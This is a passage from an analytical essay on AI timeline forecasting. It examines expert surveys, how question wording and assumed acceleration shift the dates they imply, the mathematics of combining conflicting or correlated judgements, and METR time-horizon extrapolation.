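| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, 20 or more years in the field | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, 10 or more years in the field | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |

Hanson suggested that experience might explain the difference, because he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. Experience does seem to explain part of it, although eight people are far too few for a reliable figure. The samples also covered different subjects, since Hanson's included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey named.

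AI Impacts offers two explanations for the effect of experience. Most of the progress may have been recent, so that veterans are averaging over many slow years that newcomers never saw. Or newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. (Senior researchers were also the most reluctant to call current systems intelligent in the survey by Højer and colleagues.)

If progress has sped up, a veteran and a newcomer can agree on every fact and still forecast very different dates. Suppose a field has covered 20% of the distance to its goal in 20 years, with 5 percentage points in the first 15 years and 15 in the last five. The veteran divides the remaining 80 points by the 20-year average of one point a year and gets 80 years. The newcomer, who arrived five years ago, divides the same 80 points by three a year and gets about 27. The newcomer's date is better if the recent pace continues, but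 the veteran's may be better if the last five years were an unusual burst.

People may also give a rough number like 10% without adjusting it for how long they have been in the field. If 10% describes 20 years of progress, the remaining 90% would take another 180 years at the same rate, but if it describes two years, the rest would take only 18. The formula would then produce later dates for veterans even if everyone had the same vague impression. A survey could separate these explanations by asking everyone about the same five years.

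Another odd result is that people who named a broad area, such as machine learning as a whole, gave answers that implied 32 years, while those who named a narrower area implied 44. The broad areas should take longer, because machine learning as a whole presumably reaches human level only once its subfields have. However, the counts for the two groups add up to more than the 107 responses used, so the difference may not mean much.

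### How much the assumed pace matters

Hanson had noticed no acceleration, but 67% of respondents to the 2016 survey said progress in their area was speeding up. To see what difference this makes, suppose the yearly pace of progress doubles every five years.

Suppose a field makes one unit of progress in its first five years, and the amount doubles in each five-year period after that. It makes 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, for a total of 15 in 20 years. If those 15 units are 5% of the distance to human level, the whole distance is 300 units and 285 remain. The next 20 years add 16, 32, 64 and 128 units, or 240 in total, and the last 45 units take about one more year. The field therefore reaches human level in about 21 more years, rather than the 380 it would need at the average pace of the first 20 years.

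The same reasoning gives a general formula. If the pace doubles every d years, progress after T years is proportional to 2^(T/d) − 1. Progress after t years is a fraction f of the whole, so

(2^(t/d) − 1) / (2^(T/d) − 1) = f

where T is now the total time needed. Solving for T and subtracting the t years that have passed gives

years left = d × log₂(1 + (2^(t/d) − 1)/f) − t

With t = 20, d = 5 and f = 5%, this is 5 × log₂(301) − 20, or 21.2 years.

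| Progress in 20 years | Constant pace | Pace doubles every 10 years | Pace doubles every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 years | 62 years | 33 years |
| 5% | 380 years | 39 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 180 years | 30 years | 16 years |
| 20% | 80 years | 20 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 8 years | 5 years |

Estimates of 1% and 10% imply dates 1,800 years apart if the pace is constant, but only about 17 years apart if it doubles every five years. Two researchers who agree on 5% can differ by more than 350 years if only one expects acceleration. So a forecaster trying to understand why two people give different dates should usually ask what pace they expect before asking about the fraction.

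It is hard to estimate the pace of progress from researchers' impressions. The 2016 respondents reported which half of their time in the field had seen more progress, but not how much more. For someone with 20 years in the field, the second half would have twice as much progress as the first if the pace doubled every ten years, and four times as much if it doubled every five. They would answer "the second half" in either case. Measured trends, such as the growth of time horizons, may be a better way to estimate the pace than memory.

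Past acceleration does not have to continue, either. In the example with five-year doublings, the field must eventually move about 19 times as fast as it does today, and something like more computing power or AI that does research would have to cause that. If the pace instead halves every 20 years, a field that covered 5% in its first 20 years will cover 2.5% in the next 20, then 1.25%, and its total will never exceed 10%.

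### The monkey in the tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, argued that an early success need not lie on a continuous path to the goal. This objection applies whatever the pace of progress. He called the assumption of a continuous path the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Melanie Mitchell took up the objection in a 2021 essay, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, nine years after she gave Hanson her answer of 5%.

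If Dreyfus is right, f has no meaningful value, because a field may be pursuing an approach that doesn't lead to human-level AI. Accelerating progress on that approach wouldn't bring human-level AI any closer.

The best reply is to check whether a method works outside the task it was built for. A monkey's skill at climbing doesn't help with anything else a moon landing requires, and Deep Blue's methods were of little use outside chess. But developers now use language models for translation, programming and mathematical proofs, which used to be separate problems with separate methods. When one approach keeps working on problems people considered unrelated, it is more likely to lead to general capability.

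This reply weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it, because success at proofs may not carry over to household robots or to managing people. Even if Dreyfus is right that we may not be able to judge from past successes how far away human-level AI is, it could still be close if someone finds the right approach.

A forecaster who doubts that current methods will lead to human-level AI can express that doubt as a probability. If she gives them a 40% chance of ever getting there, she can't use them alone to find a date by which human-level AI is 50% likely, however fast they improve. She also has to estimate when researchers might find a different method.

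### Asking for the date directly

Researchers can avoid fractions by asking experts for a date. Around the time Hanson was collecting answers that implied centuries, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the median expert estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. They asked different people than Hanson did, so the wording can't account for the whole difference.

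The 2016 survey asked the same people to estimate both the fraction of progress made and a date. Their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2056, exactly the year the fractions implied. AI Impacts notes that other ways of asking for the date produced less consistent answers, which weakens this support for the fraction method.

The clearest case of inconsistency comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Some respondents estimated when HLMI would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which Grace and colleagues call full automation of labour. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, 69 years later.

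An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly. Both questions also told respondents to think about whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities:

- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that no major disruption would hold back science.
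- Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that machines would automate late. Thinking about specific jobs may have made the goal seem harder.
- Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Some may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

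The question is easy to misread that way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the whole subject, describes full automation in this survey as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the instructions ruled out the deployment requirement.

Respondents' dates also depended on whether the survey asked for years or probabilities. Some respondents gave the years in which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and their answers put the 50% point 17 years away. Others gave the chance that HLMI would arrive within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

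The answers were inconsistent in another way too. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. That is three years after the date they gave for machines that beat human workers at every task. Proving theorems is one of the tasks human workers do, so it would be odd to expect those machines first.

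Even perfect answers would have to be combined. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. Suppose half the respondents are nearly certain that HLMI will arrive by 2035, and the other half are nearly certain it will arrive just after 2100. The average probability then stays close to 50% for about 65 years. A few changed answers could move the 50% date from one end of that period to the other, and almost no respondents would expect HLMI in between.

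### More surveys, the same gap

The next survey in the series came out in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results, which make the following comparison possible:

| Date of answers | HLMI, 50% chance | All occupations, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
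| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between asking about tasks and asking about occupations is shrinking, but in 2024 it was still almost three times as large as the change in the HLMI date since the series began in 2016. From then to the end of 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT and the first reasoning models, the HLMI date moved 19 years closer, from 2061 to 2042.

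This makes the surveys much better at detecting change than at supplying a date. A misleading question that is repeated each year may skew the answers by roughly the same amount, so a shift toward earlier dates still indicates that researchers expect faster progress. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that every group of experts it reviewed has shortened its estimates in recent years, but that no group's forecasts seem especially reliable.

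The 2024 figures also come from a limited group of researchers, none of whom had seen Astra or the Riemann proof when they responded. About 10% of those invited responded, and 1,580 remained after the survey team removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that the team thinks researchers at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the team sampled.

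### Had the slow scenario already happened?

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel three more detailed scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It matches a competent assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour, and it writes songs as good as those from major record labels. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help. Scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories.

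In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that the least progress respondents could choose was "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". Setting the bottom of the scale so high might have led them to expect more progress than they otherwise would have. Bouchard later pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032.

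One of the Institute's researchers replied, in a personal capacity, that some people thought the opposite, that AI had already achieved the slow scenario. Another reader thought that claim was crazy. They were all reading the same few paragraphs, and under the instructions a capability counted only if AI was about as reliable as a human professional and cost no more.

The researcher otherwise made a good case for the question. Respondents were choosing the scenario that best matched reality, so anyone who expected almost no progress could still choose "slow". More scenarios would have made a long survey longer, and the panel answers many other questions that allow for very little progress. The researcher also argued that people will disagree about how much progress a scenario represents as long as they disagree about what AI can do now.

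Bouchard is still right that nobody can tell from one version of a question how much its wording affected the answers. Grace and colleagues found their 69-year gap only because they asked about both tasks and occupations. The Institute's researcher said the panel was testing for such effects.

Events in 2026 have made the scenarios even harder to apply. An AI system helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which fits poorly with the slow scenario, where breakthroughs remain almost entirely human work. But that scenario also includes a household robot that loads dishwashers. Panellists who care mostly about mathematics could therefore choose a different scenario from those who care mostly about robots, even if they agree on all the facts.

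### A percentage of what?

The Institute originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal shows why that percentage is different from the probability of the scenario.

Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. She should therefore predict that 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of the panel will choose "rapid". Someone who reads her answer as a probability will think she gives rapid progress a 36% chance instead of 23%. At least one of the forecasters admitted misunderstanding the question, so some of the answers behind the 23% may be probabilities and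 others predicted votes.

The Institute corrected its report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), to say that experts expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". It defended the question, arguing that it can check in 2030 how the panel voted but has no agreed way to check whether progress was "rapid". It also said that its main findings don't depend on this result. Answers to the report's other questions, too, show that experts expect much less progress than the leaders of AI companies do. titotal accepts that the error doesn't undermine the whole report, but recommends also asking experts directly how likely each scenario is.

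### The dates from 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster's date was 2047.

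The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree by 2100, so it isn't when experts think AGI will have an even chance of existing. If the medians describe a single typical expert, the chance by 2050 is 80% × 50%, or 40%. It reaches 50% in about 2057 if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065.

The wording isn't entirely settled even here. A footnote in the Institute's summary describes AGI as exceeding *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person in the world is much harder than beating nine professionals out of ten, so a reader who uses the footnote's definition should expect a later date.

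An online survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 produced very different results. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five years. Only 4% said it would never exist.

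About two thirds of the Cybernews respondents think AGI is here or at most five years away, while the Institute's median expert puts the chance of AGI within the next 25 years at less than two thirds. The Cybernews sample is small and may not be typical of researchers. Its definition of AGI is also far easier to meet, because it requires a system to do a wide range of tasks well, while the Institute's requires it to outperform nearly everyone in every office job.

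Fifty-two percent of the same respondents said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% and 52% add to 118%, at least 18% of the sample must hold both views. Some of these researchers apparently expect the breakthrough within five years, or think it has already happened.

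## How much can a forecaster learn from judgements that conflict?

Suppose three researchers use the same definition of AGI, but one expects it in 10 years, another in 30, and the third in 110. A forecaster who knows nothing else about them can still put a lower limit on how wrong they are as a group.

The average of their answers is 50 years, and they differ from it by 40, 20 and 60 years. The squares of those differences are 1,600, 400 and 3,600, which average about 1,867. This is the variance of the judgements, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 43 years. If AGI arrives in t years, then

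average squared error of the judges = (50 − t)² + 1,867

The term (50 − t)² is the squared error of the average answer. It can't be negative, so the judges' root-mean-square error (the square root of their average squared error) is at least 43 years, whatever the truth turns out to be.

The same identity holds for any set of judgements a₁ to aₙ with mean m:

(1/n) Σ(aᵢ − t)² = (m − t)² + (1/n) Σ(aᵢ − m)²

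We can derive it by splitting each judge's error into the difference between the judge and the mean and the difference between the mean and the truth, then squaring the sum and averaging across judges. The cross terms cancel because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

| AGI arrives in | Error of the average answer | Root-mean-square error of the judges | Closest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 40 years | 59 years | 10 (exactly right) |
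| 30 years | 20 years | 48 years | 30 (exactly right) |
| 50 years | 0 years | 43 years | 30 (20 years off) |
| 110 years | 60 years | 74 years | 110 (exactly right) |

One of the three may be exactly right, but the spread is 43 years in every row, so the forecaster can't use it to tell which one.

### What the identity doesn't prove

The social scientist Scott Page calls the identity the Diversity Prediction Theorem, and uses it to argue that groups reason better when their members think differently. Unless the judges all agree, the squared error of their average answer is always smaller than their average squared error. But *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) warns that adding diversity can also add error. If AGI is 50 years away, the three judges' average is exactly right. Adding a fourth judge who says 250 years makes the group more diverse but moves its average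 to 100.

The advantage of averaging also depends on how a forecaster scores errors. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, an essay on the website LessWrong, describes a professor who subtracts the square root of each student's error from their grade. If all the students miss in the same direction, their grades will be lower on average if they all hand in the class average than if they keep their own answers. The same would be true of the three judges if AGI were 120 years away. The square roots of their errors would average 7.7, while the square root of the average answer's error would be 8.4. This scoring suits a planner who needs a nearly correct date and hardly cares whether a bad one is off by 70 years or 110.

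The identity follows from algebra, so it would also hold for three random numbers. It puts a lower limit on the judges' typical error, but we can't use it to tell whether they know anything about AGI.

### When an impression is evidence

An impression is evidence that AGI is near if researchers are more likely to have that impression when AGI is near than when it is far. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. To apply it, a forecaster converts the starting probability into odds and multiplies them by the ratio.

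All the numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that AGI is near, which is odds of 1 to 3. She believes that researchers would be impressed by current systems 80% of the time if AGI were near and 60% of the time if it were far. The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or 4/3, so hearing from an impressed researcher raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. If the 60% were instead 10%, the ratio would be 8, and hearing from the same researcher would raise the probability to about 73%.

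| | Easily impressed researchers | Researchers who are hard to impress |
|---|---|---|
| Impressed if AGI is near | 80% | 80% |
| Impressed if AGI is far | 60% | 10% |
| Forecaster's probability after one impressed researcher | 31% | 73% |
| After one unimpressed researcher | 14% | 7% |
| After one of each | 18% | 37% |

The last row assumes that the two researchers form their impressions independently. Their conflicting judgements don't cancel out, because the less common judgement is more informative. If most researchers are easily impressed, an unimpressed researcher's judgement is strong evidence that AGI is far off, and it outweighs her impressed colleague's. If most are hard to impress, the impressed researcher's judgement is the stronger evidence.

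The forecaster therefore needs to know how often researchers are impressed when AGI is far off, which is hard to find out. She can look at how people reacted to systems that clearly weren't close to AGI, such as Deep Blue in 1997. A researcher who has been astonished by every new model, or by none, would probably have reacted the same way whether AGI was near or far. The likelihood ratio of that reaction is close to 1, so the forecaster can ignore it without thinking the researcher foolish or dishonest.

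The strength of this evidence also depends on how the remark was selected. Suppose a journalist calls ten researchers who are hard to impress and quotes one only if they are impressed. If AGI is near, the journalist will almost certainly find someone to quote. But even if AGI is far off, the chance that at least one of the ten is impressed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 1.5, so the quotation raises the forecaster's probability to about 34% instead of 73%. A sceptical remark is weaker evidence for the same reason if the journalist was looking for a sceptic.

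### Why a thousand judges may be worth three

Asking more people helps most when they make different mistakes. If they have all read the same papers and watched the same demonstrations, they may make the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much this matters. Let n be the number of judges and ρ (rho) the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If the judges are equally accurate, they are worth

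n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The reason is that each judge's error has a shared part, with a fraction ρ of the variance, and a private part with the rest. Averaging n judges divides the private part's variance by n but leaves the shared part alone.

| Number of judges | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

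If the correlation between judges' errors is ρ = 0.3, 1,000 judges are worth about 3.3 independent ones, and no number of judges can be worth more than 1/ρ, which is also about 3.3. The same limit would apply to the 2,778 researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues. The large sample makes the survey a better guide to what AI researchers believe, but it adds very little evidence about the date of AGI.

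Nobody can measure ρ for AGI forecasts, because there is no known date to compare them with. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, reports correlations from other fields. In one study, staff at *Time* magazine forecast the number of pages it would sell, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. The correlations were 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures are for the judgements, not their errors. Good forecasters also agree because they are close to the truth, so their errors may be much less correlated than their forecasts.

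There are still good reasons to expect shared errors about AGI. Broomell and Budescu's model shows that overlap in the information available to judges matters a great deal, and AI researchers follow the same few companies' models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, adds that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives. (Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND's researchers checked and revised it.)

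The spread of the answers also doesn't reveal errors that the judges share. The three judges who said 10, 30 and 110 years disagree widely, but they may all have relied on one false assumption that makes every answer too late. If the correlation ρ between judges' errors is 0.3, the spread within a large group reflects on average only 70% of the variance in a typical judge's error. The limit of 43 years is therefore only a minimum, and the judges may be much further off.

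A forecaster who has already asked ten language-model researchers will often learn more from a roboticist than from an eleventh language-model researcher, even if the roboticist is slightly less accurate. Broomell and Budescu describe earlier work by Robin Hogarth, who found that adding experts who lower the average correlation in a group is more valuable than simply adding the most accurate individuals.

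### Should researchers split the difference?

Unlike the researchers, the forecaster has no opinion of her own to defend. Philosophers have argued at length about what someone should believe after learning that an epistemic peer, a person equally well informed and equally good at reasoning about the question, disagrees.

In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They are equally good at arithmetic, so neither has a reason to think the other made the mistake, and both should become less confident. *Conciliatory* views hold that the same reasoning applies to disagreements between peers more generally. The best known, the equal weight view, says people should give a peer's opinion as much weight as their own. *Steadfast* views hold that people may sometimes keep their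 own reading of the evidence, since someone who reasoned correctly shouldn't have to abandon their answer because someone else reasoned badly.

Both the steadfast and the conciliatory views have problems. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* points out that steadfast people often defend themselves by claiming that they have private evidence or that the other side is systematically misled. If either claim is true, the two sides were never peers, and if neither is, holding firm looks dogmatic. Conciliatory people let anyone who disagrees with them veto beliefs that seem clearly true to them. Counting how many people hold each opinion doesn't easily resolve this, because, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* (2018) notes, people don't always reach their opinions independently.

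AI researchers are rarely peers in this strict sense, because they have usually seen different things. Consider two of them, again with invented numbers. Both start with a 25% probability that AGI is near, and both consider the Riemann proof three times as likely if it is. One works at an AI company and has watched an unreleased model do a week of research unaided, which she considers four times as likely if AGI is near. The other is a roboticist who has watched robots fail in ordinary homes, which he considers half as likely if AGI is near. She ends up at 80% and he ends up at 33%. A forecaster could combine their views in three ways:

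- **Average the two probabilities.** This gives 57%.
- **Treat each researcher's whole verdict as separate evidence.** This gives 86%, which is too high because it counts the Riemann proof twice.
- **Count each observation once.** The odds are 1/3 × 3 × 4 × 1/2 = 2, which gives 67%.

Counting each observation once is the right method if the two private observations are independent. The researchers could do this themselves by telling each other what they saw, and they would then no longer disagree. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies the general problem of learning from experts whose opinions depend on shared information. But the company may forbid its employee to describe an unreleased model. The roboticist would then have to decide how far to trust evidence he can't inspect, and moving partway towards her view is reasonable if he trusts her judgement.

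Sharing evidence won't always settle a disagreement. RAND's review says that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. It compares AI forecasting to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic field, one whose members don't yet agree on what counts as evidence. If two researchers assign different likelihood ratios to the same evidence, exchanging observations will show them where they disagree but not who is right.

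The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people can't continue to disagree if they start from the same probabilities, revise them by Bayes' rule, and know each other's current opinions (and know that they know them, and so on). The theorem applies only to people who reason in this way, as noted in the LessWrong essay. Real researchers often start from different assumptions, as the sceptics and the concerned group did in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week experiment, so the theorem doesn't rule out lasting disagreement between them.

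It seems better for most AI researchers to move their views partway towards those of equally informed colleagues who disagree with them. Someone who has checked the arithmetic of a restaurant bill three times can hold firm when a companion gets a different total. Nobody can check a belief about how far away AGI is in that way, so confidence alone is not a good enough reason for a researcher to dismiss equally informed colleagues.

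### Are conflicting impressions worthless?

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives the best-known evidence for ignoring expert forecasts when they conflict. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts contradicted each other considerably. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed. Both groups most often said AI was 15 to 25 years away. If people give that answer whenever they are asked, a forecaster can learn almost nothing from it about the real date.

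The comparison with non-experts is probably mistaken, though. According to AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Armstrong and Sotala seem to have misread a column in their data, which marked predictions that relied on expert intuition rather than all predictions made by experts. The 33 predictions they treated as coming from non-experts therefore included some by experts who had used models or arguments, so the data don't show that experts do no better than everyone else. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts guesses that predictions about AI are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

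Disagreement also does not show that the judgements are worthless. A judgement is worthless only if its likelihood ratio is 1, and people can contradict each other even when their judgements have other ratios. In the example of researchers who are hard to impress, the judgements of one enthusiast and one sceptic together raised the probability from 25% to 37%.

Agreement wouldn't guarantee accuracy either. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed panels of experts whose answers he could compare with what happened, and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed. So if AI researchers all gave the same date, that would not be a good reason to trust them more, since they could easily be repeating the same mistake.

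Weighting judges by their track record is more promising than ignoring them. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) studied when a group's combined judgement can be expected to beat an individual's, including when judges are weighted by skill, which they define as the correlation between a judge's predictions and the true values. The arrival date of AGI isn't known yet, so this correlation can't be calculated for AGI forecasts, and success at forecasting next year's benchmarks has so far revealed little about who is right in the long run. RAND's review also finds no empirical basis for deciding whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject should count for more than superforecasters' skill at forecasting. Track records can justify giving less weight to someone who is badly wrong about the near future, but they can't yet identify the best judge of when AGI will arrive.

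Forecasters can also ask researchers only about what they have observed, such as which tasks an agent finished and how much help it needed. They can then combine these reports without counting a famous result twice, and make their own assumptions about how much progress is still needed. This loses some information, because an experienced researcher's overall impression may reflect patterns they can't put into words. But it keeps forecasters from mistaking researchers' different assumptions for different evidence.

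### Wider, not later

A forecaster who can't tell which judge is right can still use the spread of their estimates to measure her uncertainty. Suppose the researchers who said 10, 30 and 110 years each give a standard deviation of 15 years, which is a variance of 225. If she trusts them equally, the variance of her combined forecast is that 225 plus the variance between their three estimates, which is 1,867. Her standard deviation is then about 46 years, and about 89% of the variance comes from the researchers' disagreement.

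*Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) used a similar approach in machine learning. It measured how much a group of neural networks disagreed, which can be done without knowing the right answers. It then estimated the group's error by combining this measure with cross-validation, which tests networks on examples with known answers. AGI forecasters can measure disagreement among judges, but they have no known answers to test the judgements against. Because judges may share errors, relying on the spread of their judgements alone will tend to make forecasters underestimate their uncertainty.

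Cooke's results give a reason to ask experts for ranges as well as single dates. When one expert's central estimate was close to the truth, other experts' estimates for the same question were somewhat more likely to be close too. Whether one expert's 90% range contained the truth was much less related to whether another's did. Adding experts made a panel's stated probabilities more accurate but increased its average percentage error. Experts occasionally made enormous errors, and one such error can make an average badly wrong.

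Disagreement among experts is a reason to make a forecast wider, not later, though people sometimes argue that it means AGI must be a long way off. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 30 years, using a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 years. She gives it about a 2% chance of arriving within 20 years and about a 2% chance of taking more than 40. She then discovers that equally good judges disagree, and widens the standard deviation to 15 years without changing the centre. Both chances rise to about 25%.

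Averaging forecasts can hide disagreement between them. If three judges expect AGI in 10, 30 and 110 years, their median forecast is 30 years, but the highest forecast pulls the mean up to 50. A planner who hears only "50 years" may not realise that one of the three judges expects AGI within a decade.

Hearing other people's views can move a forecast's centre as well as widen it, and the direction depends on which views the forecaster had already heard. A forecaster who had listened only to the researcher who said 10 years should move to a later date after hearing the other two, while one who had listened only to the researcher who said 110 should move to an earlier date.

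## Can measured trends replace impressions in forecasting?

When experts' predicted dates span a century, a forecaster can instead extrapolate from a quantity that has been measured repeatedly and has grown at a steady rate. The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. The *New York Times* has compared METR's chart of time horizons to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of components on a chip.

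### How METR computes a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks to people and to AI agents. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR used 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, for the results it published up to May 2026. Each task came with written instructions and a program that scored the result. Typically, about four professionals made timed attempts at a task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

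Each agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is how long the task takes a person. A more capable model has a higher α, while β describes how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

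For an imaginary model with α = 1.2 and β = 0.6, and with t in hours, that gives 2², or four hours. The same curve gives much shorter horizons to anyone who wants the model to succeed more often:

| Success rate required | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours |
| 80% | 48 minutes |
| 95% | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 1 minute 10 seconds |

A model with a four-hour horizon can succeed consistently at some four-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having a 50% chance at each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

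The horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks METR had. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, at about 16 hours, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

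On 20 November, METR published a longer and more varied set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The Information reported that, in the new results, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about a work week and the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months (relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal, 2026).

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

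The research group Epoch AI instead combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Nguyen and Fithian trace both measures to item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the same results. Because the benchmarks overlap, Epoch can compare models that weren't all tested on the same ones.

The index covers more than METR's tasks but is harder to interpret, since a ten-point gain doesn't correspond to anything outside the index. Forecasters often convert it into time horizons. Ramez Naam's November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the usual rule of thumb, which is that a five-point gain on the index has accompanied one doubling of the 80% horizon. A forecaster who uses this rule shouldn't count the two measures as independent evidence, because the rule comes from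 models that METR had already tested.

### Extending the line from 16 hours

If a horizon starts at h hours and doubles every d months, it reaches H hours after d × log₂(H/h) months. The table starts from 16 hours and uses three published doubling times. The targets are 167 hours (about a month of full-time work) and 2,000 hours (about a year).

| Doubling time | Source | Months to reach 167 hours | Months to reach 2,000 hours |
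|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 update, for models since 2024 | 10 | 20 |
| 3.6 months | The Information, on METR's November 2026 results | 12 | 25 |
| 7 months | METR's original paper, for models since 2019 | 24 | 49 |

The January figure comes from METR's (2026) release of the Time Horizon 1.1 task set, and the seven-month figure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The fastest and slowest rates imply dates for the year-long task that are more than two years apart, although both rates come from the same organisation and describe overlapping periods.

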